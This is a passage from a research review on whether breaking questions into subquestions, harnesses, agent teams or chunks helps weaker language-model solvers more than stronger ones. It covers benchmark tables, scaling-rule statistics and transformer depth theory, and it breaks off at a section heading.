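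Five builders wrote harnesses for both GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the stronger solver on these benchmarks. The harnesses raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 48.8 to 75.0 percent, a gain of 26 points, and Gemini's from 76.1 to 87.1 percent, a gain of 11. GPT-5.4-mini also gained more in log-odds (1.15 compared with 0.75), but the harnesses removed similar shares of each solver's errors, 51 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and 46 percent for Gemini.

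The results for each benchmark are less uniform.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini alone | Gain | Gemini 3.5 Flash alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50 | +39 | 49 | +42 |
| Hi-ToM | 57 | +16 | 82 | −4 |
| MMToM-QA | 41 | +28 | 75 | +9 |
| MuMA-ToM | 47 | +24 | 98 | −2 |

On BigToM, the two solvers started with about the same score and gained about the same amount. Nearly all of Gemini's average gain came from this benchmark. Qian and colleagues conclude that the size of the gain depends on how much room a solver has to improve, and they found a correlation of 0.75 between the two. Each benchmark has at least 600 questions, so chance variation in the baseline scores explains little of this correlation. But the correlation is partly mechanical, for the same reason as in the scene editor: a solver that barely takes part will end up with the same score however strong it is. On BigToM,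 code answered about 94 percent of the questions without GPT-5.4-mini.

In the extreme case, a harness by Claude Opus 4.7 answered essentially every question in code and scored 87.9 percent. It is odd to call that a gain for the solver, GPT-5.4-mini, which contributed nothing. Among harnesses for that solver, those that answered a larger share of questions in code tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.72), although stronger builders also tended to write more such code. But a harness by Claude Sonnet 4.6 still scored 87.0 percent while leaving more than half of the questions to GPT-5.4-mini.

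Harnesses sometimes made Gemini, the stronger solver, worse. Across the 20 pairings of builder and benchmark, Gemini fell below its unaided score nine times, while GPT-5.4-mini never did. The losses came mostly on Hi-ToM and MuMA-ToM, where Gemini was already strong. The builders seem to have anticipated some of this, because they left more of the work to Gemini. On MuMA-ToM, 73 percent of the harnesses for Gemini relied on the model alone, compared with 40 percent of those for GPT-5.4-mini. The two solvers received different help, so their gains are harder to compare.

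### Can extra structure hold a strong solver back?

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) reports a similar reversal from changing only the prompt. The experiment compared three prompts on GSM8K problems: the bare question, the question with a request to think step by step, and a stricter version. The strict prompt told the model to show every calculation, use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and ignore common sense. It didn't supply subquestions, so the experiment tests rigid instructions more than decomposition.

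| Solver | Problems | Bare question | Step by step | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 86.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 94.0 |

The strict rules worked better than ordinary step-by-step prompting for the two older models and worse for GPT-5. Khan calls this reversal a "prompting inversion". With the strict rules, one older model solved two more problems out of 100 and the other solved four more, differences that could easily be chance. GPT-5's decline is better established, since it solved 31 fewer problems, a difference of nearly three standard errors.

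One of the problems shows how the strict rules could do harm. In it, Ben's iPhone is "two times older" than Suzy's, which is one year old. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5 took this to mean that Ben's phone is two years old, which is the intended reading. With the strict rules, a rule against common sense led it to add two years to Suzy's one, and its final answer was wrong.

Plain step-by-step prompting, however, helped GPT-5 about as much as the older models when the gains are measured in log-odds (0.52, compared with 0.50 and 0.59). GPT-5 gained fewer points, 2.4 compared with 5.0 for each older model, because it had fewer errors left to correct.

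All of this needs caution because Khan asked each question only once per prompt. The GPT-5 version named in the paper is also dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear which model produced those scores.

### Does teamwork stop paying above 45 percent?

Dividing a task among several agents adds messages, waiting and repeated work to the work of splitting the question. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether dividing the work improves results despite this overhead. They measured 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks. Teams and single agents had the same overall budget.

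The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In some, agents worked separately or debated one another, which is not decomposition in the sense used here. The centralized team is the closest match, because an orchestrator hands out subtasks and combines the results. The table lists the benchmarks in order of single-agent accuracy and gives the centralized team's average score on each.

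| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralized team | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 31.9 | +0.1 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 27.8 | −6.6 |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | 63.1 | **+28.2** |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2 | 50.6 | −1.6 |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 28.2 | **−28.6** |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 62.1 | −0.8 |

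From their full set of results, Kim and colleagues derived a rule that adding agents stops helping once a single agent exceeds about 45 percent accuracy. In the averages above, no centralized team gained on a benchmark where the single agent scored above 45 percent, which agrees with the rule. The averages fit the rule less well below that threshold, where teamwork clearly helped on only one of three benchmarks.

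Task structure explains the extremes better than the baseline does. In Finance Agent, one agent can study company filings while others study news and operations, and the orchestrator then combines three useful reports. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so two of the three agents had nothing useful to do.

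### How strong is the evidence for the rule?

The 45 percent threshold comes from an equation that predicts a system's score from properties of the model, the task and the team. Two of its terms give the rule. If P is single-agent accuracy and N is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, both rescaled to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, those terms add up to

(0.040 − 0.236P)N.

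Adding agents helps when the bracket is positive and hurts when it is negative. The bracket is zero at P = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45 percent.

The 0.040 estimate is too uncertain to establish a threshold. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and its p-value is 0.487, so the data are compatible with no effect. Even if the 0.236 estimate were exact, that interval would allow a threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below average single-agent accuracy to 0.66 above it.

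The evidence for the 0.236 coefficient, which makes the benefit of extra agents decline as baselines rise, is weaker than its p-value of 0.004 suggests. That p-value treats the 260 configurations as independent, but they come from only six benchmarks. After correcting for this, Kim and colleagues describe the decline as a "directional pattern" rather than a confirmed effect.

They nevertheless call capability saturation their most robust finding, because the term for single-agent accuracy by itself remains significant. That term's coefficient is positive (0.250), which means that systems score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher. This would be true whether or not the benefit of teamwork declined.

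The equation correctly predicted the best of the five designs for 87 percent of configurations left out of the fitting, though the fitting included others from the same benchmarks. It predicted scores much less reliably when a whole benchmark was left out. In a further check on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the threshold correctly predicted whether teamwork would help in 15 of 16 cases. However, each case had only 20 tasks, and the comparison used whichever of the four teams did best. Yang and Shi simulated a check of that size and found that it would reach 15 out of 16 only 4 percent of the time, even if gains did decline with baseline accuracy.

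### A test of the rule in customer service

Yang and Shi then tested the rule on a new kind of task, in about 7,950 simulated conversations. An agent had to help a customer of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company while following the company's written policy. Another language model played the customer. In the team version, an orchestrator planned and talked to the customer, a second agent used the database, and a third advised on policy. All three agents in a team used the same model.

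The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the study's basic technical checks, and tied in the remaining one. In the main analysis of 12 combinations, the team did 28 points worse on average (95 percent confidence interval, 12 to 44 points worse).

The rule was right in all ten combinations where the single agent scored clearly above 45 percent, but so was the simpler rule that a single agent always wins. The two rules made different predictions only in the two combinations where the single agent scored clearly below 45 percent. The 45 percent rule predicted that teamwork would help in both, but it lowered the scores by 13 and 22 points.

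Both failures came from the telecoms tasks. Comparing models on those tasks alone avoids mixing solver strength with the difficulty of different companies' tasks.

| Model | Single agent | Team | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 32.7 | 19.3 | −13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0 | 12.0 | −22 |
| GPT-5-mini | 77.3 | 66.0 | −11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.3 | 10.7 | −81 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94.7 | 23.3 | −71 |

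The two strongest solvers lost by far the most. But GPT-5-mini lost slightly less than GPT-5-nano, even though it scored more than twice as high on its own, so solver strength at best partly explains the losses.

Yang and Shi's formal test was just as inconclusive. To avoid measuring a gain against its own baseline, they ranked each model by its scores with the other two companies. The estimated slope was −0.41, so a model 10 points stronger would gain about 4 points less from teamwork. The confidence interval runs from −1.51 to +0.68, so that model could gain anywhere from 15 points less to 7 points more. The experiment shows that this team did badly, but it doesn't show whether stronger solvers gain less.

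Part of the loss came from limiting each team to four times the tokens of a fairly long single-agent conversation. Conversations that reached this limit account for about three quarters of the average loss. Without the limit, the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite team matched the single agent on the telecoms tasks but used 5.5 times as many tokens. The GPT-5-nano team still scored 10 points below the single agent.

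The team clearly outscored the solver working alone only when a different model played the airline customer. GPT-5-nano then scored 37.3 percent alone and 10 points more as a team, as the rule predicts. This was one of many comparisons, and the gain was not statistically distinguishable from the gain with the original customer. Still, a weak solver may benefit from this kind of team under some conditions.

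The strongest reason not to generalize from these losses is a flaw in the team. The orchestrator ordered changes to the database without seeing descriptions of the database tools, which only the database agent had. Yang and Shi had planned to repair and rerun any team that executed fewer than 90 percent of its orders as written, and this team executed 25 percent. They tried a repair on a few tasks but did not repeat the main experiment.

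### Why dividing can be redundant for a strong solver

A strong solver may already divide the question while it works. Let h be the chance that a solver finds a usable division by itself, and q the chance that the decomposer supplies one. As before, A is the solver's accuracy with a usable division and B its accuracy without one. The gain from dividing is then

[qA + (1 − q)B] − [hA + (1 − h)B] = (q − h)(A − B).

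Suppose the decomposer supplies a usable division 90 percent of the time. A weak solver finds one on its own 20 percent of the time (h = 0.2), and it answers correctly 50 percent of the time with a usable division (A) and 10 percent without one (B). The decomposer raises this solver's accuracy by 28 percentage points. A strong solver with h = 0.9, A = 95 percent and B = 50 percent gains nothing, because it already finds a usable division as often as the decomposer does.

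The gain from a better decomposer can follow a different pattern because it does not depend on h. If the decomposer improves from supplying a usable division half the time to 90 percent of the time, the weak solver gains 16 points and the strong one gains 18. The strong solver gains nothing from having its work divided, but it gains slightly more than the weak one from the better decomposer because the poor decomposer had been lowering its score. Evidence that strong solvers don't need their work divided therefore does not support Wu and colleagues' claim that weak solvers gain more from a better decomposer.

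The evidence that strong solvers divide questions internally is mostly indirect. The machine-reading results fit this explanation, and so does Liu and colleagues' finding that a separate plan added nothing to chain of thought for GPT-4o-mini on GSM8K. Khan suggests that stronger models have already learned the habits that strict prompts are meant to impose, but did not test this. A direct test would be to check whether the decomposer's subquestions appear in the solver's own working. If the explanation is right, supplying the subquestions should help mainly on questions where the solver had not already found them.

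Dividing work also loses information that a solver would keep if it wrote out its own steps. Kim and colleagues point out that a single agent keeps everything it has seen in one record, while a team has to compress that record into messages. Agents then have to work without the details those messages leave out. The loss should be smaller in simpler systems that give the solver the original question along with the subquestions, as Wu's and Liu's did.

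Such losses appeared in the orders that Yang and Shi's orchestrator sent to the database agent. About 13 percent named a nonexistent tool, and another 19 percent used the wrong parameter names. The database agent corrected these errors, but it refused or diverted a further 41 percent of the orders. When the orchestrator could see the tool descriptions, the share of orders carried out as written rose to 72 percent, in a trial with only 18 orders.

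Yang and Shi also had a single agent follow the team's cycle of planning and review under the same token limit, to separate the overhead of handoffs from that of planning.

| Task and model | Ordinary single agent | Single agent that plans and reviews | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 |
| Telecoms, GPT-5-nano | 32.7 | 27.3 | 19.3 |
| Airline, GPT-5-nano | 42.7 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

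Planning and review made no detectable difference in any row. On the telecoms tasks, the team scored 24 and 8 points below the single agent that planned, so the drop came from splitting the work between agents or from hiding the tool descriptions from the team's planner. The solvers in these two comparisons were also the weakest in the study on those tasks, so losses from the handover can cancel the benefit of dividing the work for weak solvers too.

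## Which weaknesses of a solver does decomposition relieve?

Decomposition can only help if something limits the solver when it tackles the whole question at once. The solver might have too little computation before answering, fail to combine facts it knows, get confused by long inputs, or face a problem with too many parts. For weak solvers to gain more, the limit must also affect them more than it affects strong ones. Researchers have measured this difference for some limits and only assumed it for others.

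### Too little computation per token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can take before it produces a token. To say immediately when the world's longest bridge opened, a model has to identify the bridge in the lower layers and find the date in the remaining ones. If it writes the bridge's name first, the name becomes part of its input, and the model can use all its layers to find the date.

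Computer scientists describe this limit with TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve however long the input gets. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in this class. The proofs assume a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much written steps add to what a transformer can solve, for an input of length n.

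| Number of written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Little or nothing more |
| Proportional to n | Anything that a finite-state machine can compute |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in. For example, such a machine can track the order of five cups as someone shuffles them n times. A transformer can do the same by writing down the order after each shuffle. Without written steps it probably cannot do this for every n, because researchers widely believe that the problem lies outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) adds that T written steps let a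 transformer compute anything that a circuit with T gates can compute.

These theorems describe what a transformer could do with ideal weights, which training may never find. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results also need an idealized form of attention (the mechanism that combines information from different tokens) and a small change to the standard architecture. The limits concern inputs that grow without bound, so they have little bearing on a school mathematics problem. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated that a related theorem would guarantee that Qwen2.5-7B fails without written steps only once the prompt's length in tokens is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits.

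Larger models usually have more layers, so this limit should affect small solvers more. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper bounds on how many operations Gemma 3 models can carry out one after another for each token. The bound is 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters and only 2.6 times as high, at 11,662, for the one with 27 billion. But a modest increase in depth can still matter a lot. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill, 2025) proves that a transformer can simulate finite-state machines if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. At that rate, doubling the layers would square the length that a model can handle, for example from 100 symbols to 10,000.

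### Do written steps help weaker models more?

Kurtulush tested three models with and without written reasoning. The direct answers had tight length limits, such as 32 tokens on GSM8K, to stop the models from writing out their reasoning. Within benchmarks, direct answers became less accurate as problems required more steps that depended on earlier ones, while accuracy with written reasoning stayed roughly level. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with written reasoning.

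| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8 → 73.6 | 23.1 → 91.1 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 4.7 → 63.3 | 16.8 → 84.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 51.8 → 61.0 | 74.4 → 45.7 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

On mathematics, the smaller Qwen model gained more from written steps than the larger one did. It gained 68 points on both GSM8K and MATH, while the larger model gained 54 and 55. The smaller model also gained more in log-odds (3.5 against 3.1 on GSM8K, and 3.3 against 2.7 on MATH), so the larger model's smaller room for improvement does not explain the difference. But Llama, the weakest of the three at answering directly, gained fewer points than the smaller Qwen. On programming, the smaller Qwen lost 29 points and the larger one gained 23. Written steps added at most 4.6 points on two multiple-choice tests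 of knowledge and science, where most questions need few dependent steps.

There is some evidence that a shortage of computation per token affects weaker solvers more, but it comes mostly from one pair of models on mathematics, and it concerns written steps rather than decomposers. A solver that writes out its own reasoning already avoids most of this limit, so a list of subquestions helps it only if the list contains better steps than the solver would have chosen.

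### Tasks that a model can learn only in parts

Written steps can also make a task easier to learn. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, prove this for a parity problem. A network receives d bits and has to report whether a certain half of them contains an odd or even number of ones, without being told which half. Training on final answers alone gives it almost no useful signal, because a network that has found all but one of the relevant bits still does no better than guessing.

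Including the answers to subtasks in the training data remedies this. The first subtasks give the parity of neighbouring pairs of relevant bits, and later ones combine those results two at a time. If the relevant bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the first pair is odd and the second is even, so the four bits together are odd. Each subtask depends on only two earlier values, so the network can learn it easily. The number of training updates needed then grows as a polynomial in d, whereas without the subtasks it grows exponentially, at least for the standard form of training that the proof covers.

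Wies and colleagues extend the result to every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A network can learn any of these problems efficiently if its training data includes enough subtask answers. Without those answers, no efficient method can learn some of these problems, if standard assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory hold. The proof also shows that the final answer's error rate is at most the sum of the subtasks' error rates, each measured with correct inputs. For example, ten subtasks with 1 percent error each give a final error rate of at most 10 percent.

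The proof applies to a simple recurrent network, an older design that reads one token at a time. Wies and colleagues tested transformers only on the parity puzzle. A transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used 2018 language model, had not learned the 32-bit version after more than 2 million training steps, but learned it easily when the training included subtask answers.

This result is about training, whereas Wu and colleagues gave subquestions to solvers that were already trained. Subquestions can still help such a solver if it has learned the individual steps but not the whole task. The theorem applies to every efficient learner, so it gives no reason to expect this more often in weak solvers. A weak solver may also have learned fewer of the steps, in which case the subquestions would be as hard for it as the original question.

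### Knowing two facts without joining them

A model may correctly answer which bridge is the longest and when that bridge opened, yet fail when asked directly when the longest bridge opened. Press and colleagues, who introduced self-ask, named this failure the compositionality gap. They measured how often a model missed the combined question when it could answer both parts. In 2022 they tested GPT-3 models on two-step questions about celebrities and general knowledge. The gap was about 40 percent and did not shrink as the models grew.

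*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found the gap again in newer models. Its tasks include giving the birth year of a book's author, and adding 100 to a number and then doubling the result.

The order in which a transformer looks up facts helps to explain the gap. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) altered a model's internal representation of each entity in a chain of facts to see which layers mattered. Altering the first entity had the most effect in the first layer, while altering the second had an effect mainly in the second and third layers. The model was finding the facts one after another in successive layers. If it finds the first fact in too late a layer, too few layers remain to find the second. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a five-step task in which some intermediate results appeared inside the layers but the final answer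 did not.

Part of the limit comes from training rather than from the number of layers. According to *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026), even frontier models manage only a few steps without writing anything down. But fine-tuned models reached at least five times as many when the researchers added a simple extra training objective.

Subquestions let a solver look up one fact at a time and read its earlier answers, so it doesn't have to combine facts without writing out the steps. This may help strong solvers more than weak ones. Suppose that two solvers each miss 40 percent of the questions for which they know both facts, and that out of 100 questions, the weak solver knows both facts for 20 and the strong one for 80. The weak solver then misses 8 of those questions and the strong one misses 32, so perfect subquestions could raise their scores by at most 8 and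 32 points respectively. If this 40 percent gap stays constant as models improve, stronger solvers should therefore gain more from subquestions, as long as they otherwise answer without writing out their steps.

The Bamboogle scores fit this reasoning. Every question in that set joins two facts, yet Vicuna, the weakest solver in Wu and colleagues' study, did no better with subquestions than without them. It may have lacked too many of the facts, or it may already have been writing out the intermediate step.

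### Getting lost in long inputs

Models often become less accurate as their input gets longer, even when it fits within their official length limit. One remedy is to cut the text into chunks, have the solver read each chunk separately, and merge the results. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sets out when this should work. In the paper's system, a decomposer (the "planner") writes the instructions, and one solver model both reads the chunks and merges the results.

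They express the system's score, as a share of a perfect score, as a product of three ratios:

ρ = ρ_task × ρ_merge × ρ_model

- ρ_task is the share of the perfect score still within reach after the cut, given perfect notes on every chunk and the best possible merging. It falls when the answer depends on connections between chunks.
- ρ_merge is the share of that score which the actual merging step achieves with the same perfect notes.
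- ρ_model is the share that survives when the solver's real notes replace the perfect ones. Shorter chunks should raise it, because the solver gets less confused.

If the three ratios were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75, the system would keep 54 percent of a perfect score. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each source of error adds its own loss.

One of the team's tasks is to find a number by rank in a long list, such as the second smallest. Suppose the two smallest numbers are 3 and 8 in the first chunk, and 5 and 6 in the second. The decomposer prompts the solver to report the two smallest numbers from each chunk. The merging step then receives 3, 8, 5 and 6, and correctly picks 5. Splitting the list loses nothing here, so ρ_task is 1. But the correct answer depends on the instructions. If the solver had reported only the second smallest number in each chunk, the merging step would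 have received 8 and 6 and could not have recovered the 5.

When the models read lists of 128,000 tokens all at once, GPT-4o found the right number 33 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B found it 9 percent of the time. Llama reached 57 percent when the lists were split into chunks of 16,000 tokens. It scored at least 39 percent with every chunk size from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, so it beat GPT-4o's score on the unsplit lists across that whole range.

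Llama's score with chunks is close to the 55 percent it gets on a complete list of 16,000 tokens, so reading eight chunks instead of one barely lowered its score. The merging step needs only the answer and the numbers that rank ahead of it, which in the example are 5 and 3. A mistake about any other number, such as the 8 or the 6, does no harm unless the solver reports something smaller than 5 in its place. If all eight sets of notes had to be correct, and each were correct 55 percent of the time, the system would succeed less than 1 percent of the time.

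Xu and colleagues also prove that, once a text is long enough, processing it in chunks must outperform giving it whole to the strong model. The proof assumes that the strong model's loss (the negative logarithm of the share of the score it keeps) grows faster than linearly with length, and that the loss from each chunk stays below some fixed amount. The result depends mainly on the first assumption, which cannot hold indefinitely on a multiple-choice test because guessing keeps accuracy above zero and so caps the loss.

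The number-finding result compares a weaker solver that uses chunks with a stronger one that doesn't, so it can't show which of them gains more from chunking. A simpler task, finding the value that belongs to a given key in a long list of pairs, gives better evidence. These are the solver's accuracies, in percent, when it reads the whole list at once.

| Length in tokens | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
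|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 88 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 32,000 | 24 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 128,000 | 1 | 15 | 60 | 100 |

As inputs get longer, the smallest model breaks down first, while GPT-4o does not break down. At 128,000 tokens, splitting the input into 16,000-token chunks raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 15 to 100 percent and GPT-4o-mini's from 60 to 100, while GPT-4o had no room to improve. Of the limits considered here, the limit on input length has the clearest evidence of affecting weaker solvers more. All four models date from 2024, and current ones will break down at different lengths.

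Splitting the input into chunks doesn't help every weak solver or every task. Llama-3.2-3B found the right number in only 23 percent of lists of 1,000 tokens, so shorter inputs could not have helped it much. In another task, the solver had to name a character whose name was missing from a script. Cutting the script into chunks of 1,000 tokens lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 19 to 12 percent and Llama-3.1-70B's from 18 to 4 percent, because the clues were scattered across the script.

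### Problems with too many parts

A short problem can also overwhelm a solver if it requires many operations. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025), a model splits a problem into parts and keeps splitting them until each is simple enough to solve directly. It then merges the answers in stages.

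Each part has a label that other parts can use to refer to its answer. For example, one task is to replace each word in a list with its length and then reverse the order. For the list "Lucy, Abdou, Olivier", part P-1 finds the lengths, which are 4, 5 and 7. Part P-2 reads "Reverse the list: {P-1}", and a program inserts the three numbers before the model receives it. When the model merges answers, it may also correct mistakes it finds.

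Llama 3 70B did all the splitting, solving and merging. In the main test, it had to take the letter at a given position in each word of a list and join the letters. The table shows its accuracy on 100 problems of each size, both for prompts with examples of this task and for prompts with examples of other tasks only.

| Words in the list | Examples of this task | Examples of other tasks |
|---|---|---|
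| 5 | 98% | 93% |
| 10 | 91% | 85% |
| 20 | 85% | 71% |
| 50 | 80% | 42% |
| 70 | 84% | 28% |
| 90 | 45% | 11% |

Splitting the task was compared with undivided methods that sampled several solutions and chose the most consistent answer. Splitting brought no benefit on short lists. With examples of other tasks, it overtook chain of thought between 10 and 20 words, and with examples of this task, it overtook least-to-most prompting between 20 and 50. On the task of reversing word lengths, it overtook the undivided methods between 5 and 7 words. Extra computation cannot explain these gains, because the undivided methods used more computation at every list size when each output token is counted as three input tokens.

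Accuracy still fell on long lists, partly because they needed more calls to the model, and each call was another chance for an error. With examples of other tasks, a problem with 5 words took 4 calls and one with 90 words took about 26.

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also derive conditions that splitting must meet to be worthwhile. Let D be the chance of a correct split, M the chance of a correct merge, and aᵢ the solver's accuracy on part i of w parts. The accuracy of the whole process is then

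D × M × a₁ × a₂ × … × a_w.

Each factor is at most 1, so the product cannot exceed D × M or any single factor. Splitting can therefore beat a direct accuracy of p only if D × M and the solver's accuracy on every part are all greater than p. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee an improvement. With perfect splitting and merging, a solver that is 50 percent accurate on each of two parts is 25 percent accurate overall, which is worse than a direct accuracy of 30 percent.

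The first condition is easier for a weak solver to meet. A solver that is 95 percent accurate on the whole problem needs nearly perfect splitting and merging to meet it, while one that is 20 percent accurate can meet it despite many mistakes in both. But a weak solver will probably also merge less accurately, and in this system it would have to do the splitting too. A separate, stronger decomposer would raise D, but M would still depend on the solver.

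The experiment used only one model, so it does not directly compare weak and strong solvers. If only the difference between a solver's ability and a problem's difficulty mattered, as in the logistic model, a weaker solver would begin to benefit at a smaller problem size than Llama 3 70B did. Poorer splitting and merging by the weaker solver would raise that size, and which effect is stronger remains an open question.

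## What can stop a weak solver from using good subquestions?

A solver with a good list of subquestions may not have to join facts in a single step or read a whole document at once. It still has to answer each subquestion, carry the answers into later steps, and combine them. The capacity hypothesis is that weak solvers fail at some of this work. The best way to test this is to give solvers of different strengths a correct plan and see where they go wrong.

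### Five possible causes

The question about Messi and Ronaldo can go wrong in at least five ways, even with a perfect list of subquestions.

| Cause | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The solver does not know Ronaldo's age | Its score rises when the prompt includes the fact |
| Low per-step accuracy | It gets each age right only four times in five | It completes about as many lists as its accuracy on single steps predicts |
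| Losing track of earlier answers | It finds that Ronaldo is 41, then uses another age | Restating its earlier answers before each subquestion helps |
| Failing to combine answers | It has both ages right but picks Messi | It still fails when the prompt supplies every answer except the last |
| Failing to follow instructions or format | It replies "41" instead of giving a name | A simpler format or a more lenient grader raises its score |

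A solver that lacks knowledge or has low per-step accuracy cannot answer the subquestions reliably. The capacity hypothesis is about solvers that can answer them but still fail, so supporting it requires evidence of one of the other three causes.

Researchers can estimate how much each cause contributes by removing one at a time. The solver in the earlier example gets 80 percent of single steps right but completes only 30 percent of three-step lists, instead of the expected 51 percent. If restating its earlier answers raised its completion rate to 42 percent, losing track of those answers would account for 12 of the 21 missing percentage points. Errors in combining and formatting would be the most likely causes of the other 9.

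Wu, Bai and colleagues' Vicuna models showed two of these failures after extra training. One changed its answer about the white fibre halfway through the robe problem, and others gave the answer to a subquestion as their final answer. These single examples don't show how often each failure happens.

### A test that supplies the plan and the facts

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and then 57.

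The team tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them write out any working. All except the two smallest models got almost every first total right. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although all had the same plan and facts.

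If a solver has a constant accuracy p at each step and never corrects a mistake, its chance of an error-free run falls to one half after

H = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

steps. That is about 14 steps at 95 percent accuracy, 69 at 99 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent. Such differences in accuracy matter much less on short lists, and Wu, Bai and colleagues allowed at most three subquestions, so small slips of this kind probably explain little of Vicuna's trouble.

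Qwen3-32B's accuracy, however, must have fallen after the first few turns. At a constant 99 percent per turn, the model would have lasted about 69 turns instead of 15.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues tested the parts of the task separately. Models looked up numbers and added two given numbers almost perfectly, even over many turns. Their accuracy slowly fell when they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, and it was lowest when they also had to look the numbers up. This is close to what the capacity hypothesis describes, because the models could do each operation alone but could not keep doing them together. The task is artificial, though, and looking up a word is much simpler than answering a subquestion in ordinary language.

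Formatting errors explain only a small part of the failures. They affected around a tenth of answers in most cases, but more for Qwen3-8B, which often wrote something like "39 + 51 = 90" when the instructions allowed only the total. The team counted this as an error because the model was including its working in the answer. An apparent failure to follow instructions can therefore come from a lack of space to calculate. When the team let Qwen3 models reason first in a two-word version of the task, formatting errors became negligible.

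### Do earlier mistakes lead to later ones?

A model's accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because it contains the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these two causes by replacing the model's earlier totals with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measuring its accuracy at turn 100. To be correct, the model only had to add the new number to the previous total, whether or not that total was right.

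Even with a fully correct history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Length alone therefore harms weaker solvers more. But adding errors to the history made large models less accurate too. Sinha's team calls this self-conditioning and suggests that models continue the patterns in their context, including mistakes.

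Self-conditioning begins only after a model's first mistake, so it can't explain why an error-free run ends. It matters more when a solver could still recover, or when later subquestions don't depend on earlier ones. For example, getting Messi's age wrong might make a solver more likely to get Ronaldo's wrong too. Weak solvers would face this problem more often because they make more mistakes.

Something similar may happen in practical tasks. The team estimated from written descriptions of failed runs that about 20 percent of failures on GAIA, the tool-use benchmark, resembled self-conditioning, compared with 33 percent for an online shopping test and 48 percent for one set in simulated households. These estimates are rough because deciding what counts as repeating an earlier mistake takes judgement.

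Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had rewarded them for correct results instead of likely continuations. Another is that the set-up removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they started each turn fresh. Removing old turns from the conversation also helped a Gemma model without thinking, which supports the second explanation. Asking Gemma models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and asking models to recheck their earlier totals had mixed results.

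### Supplying the algorithm for a puzzle

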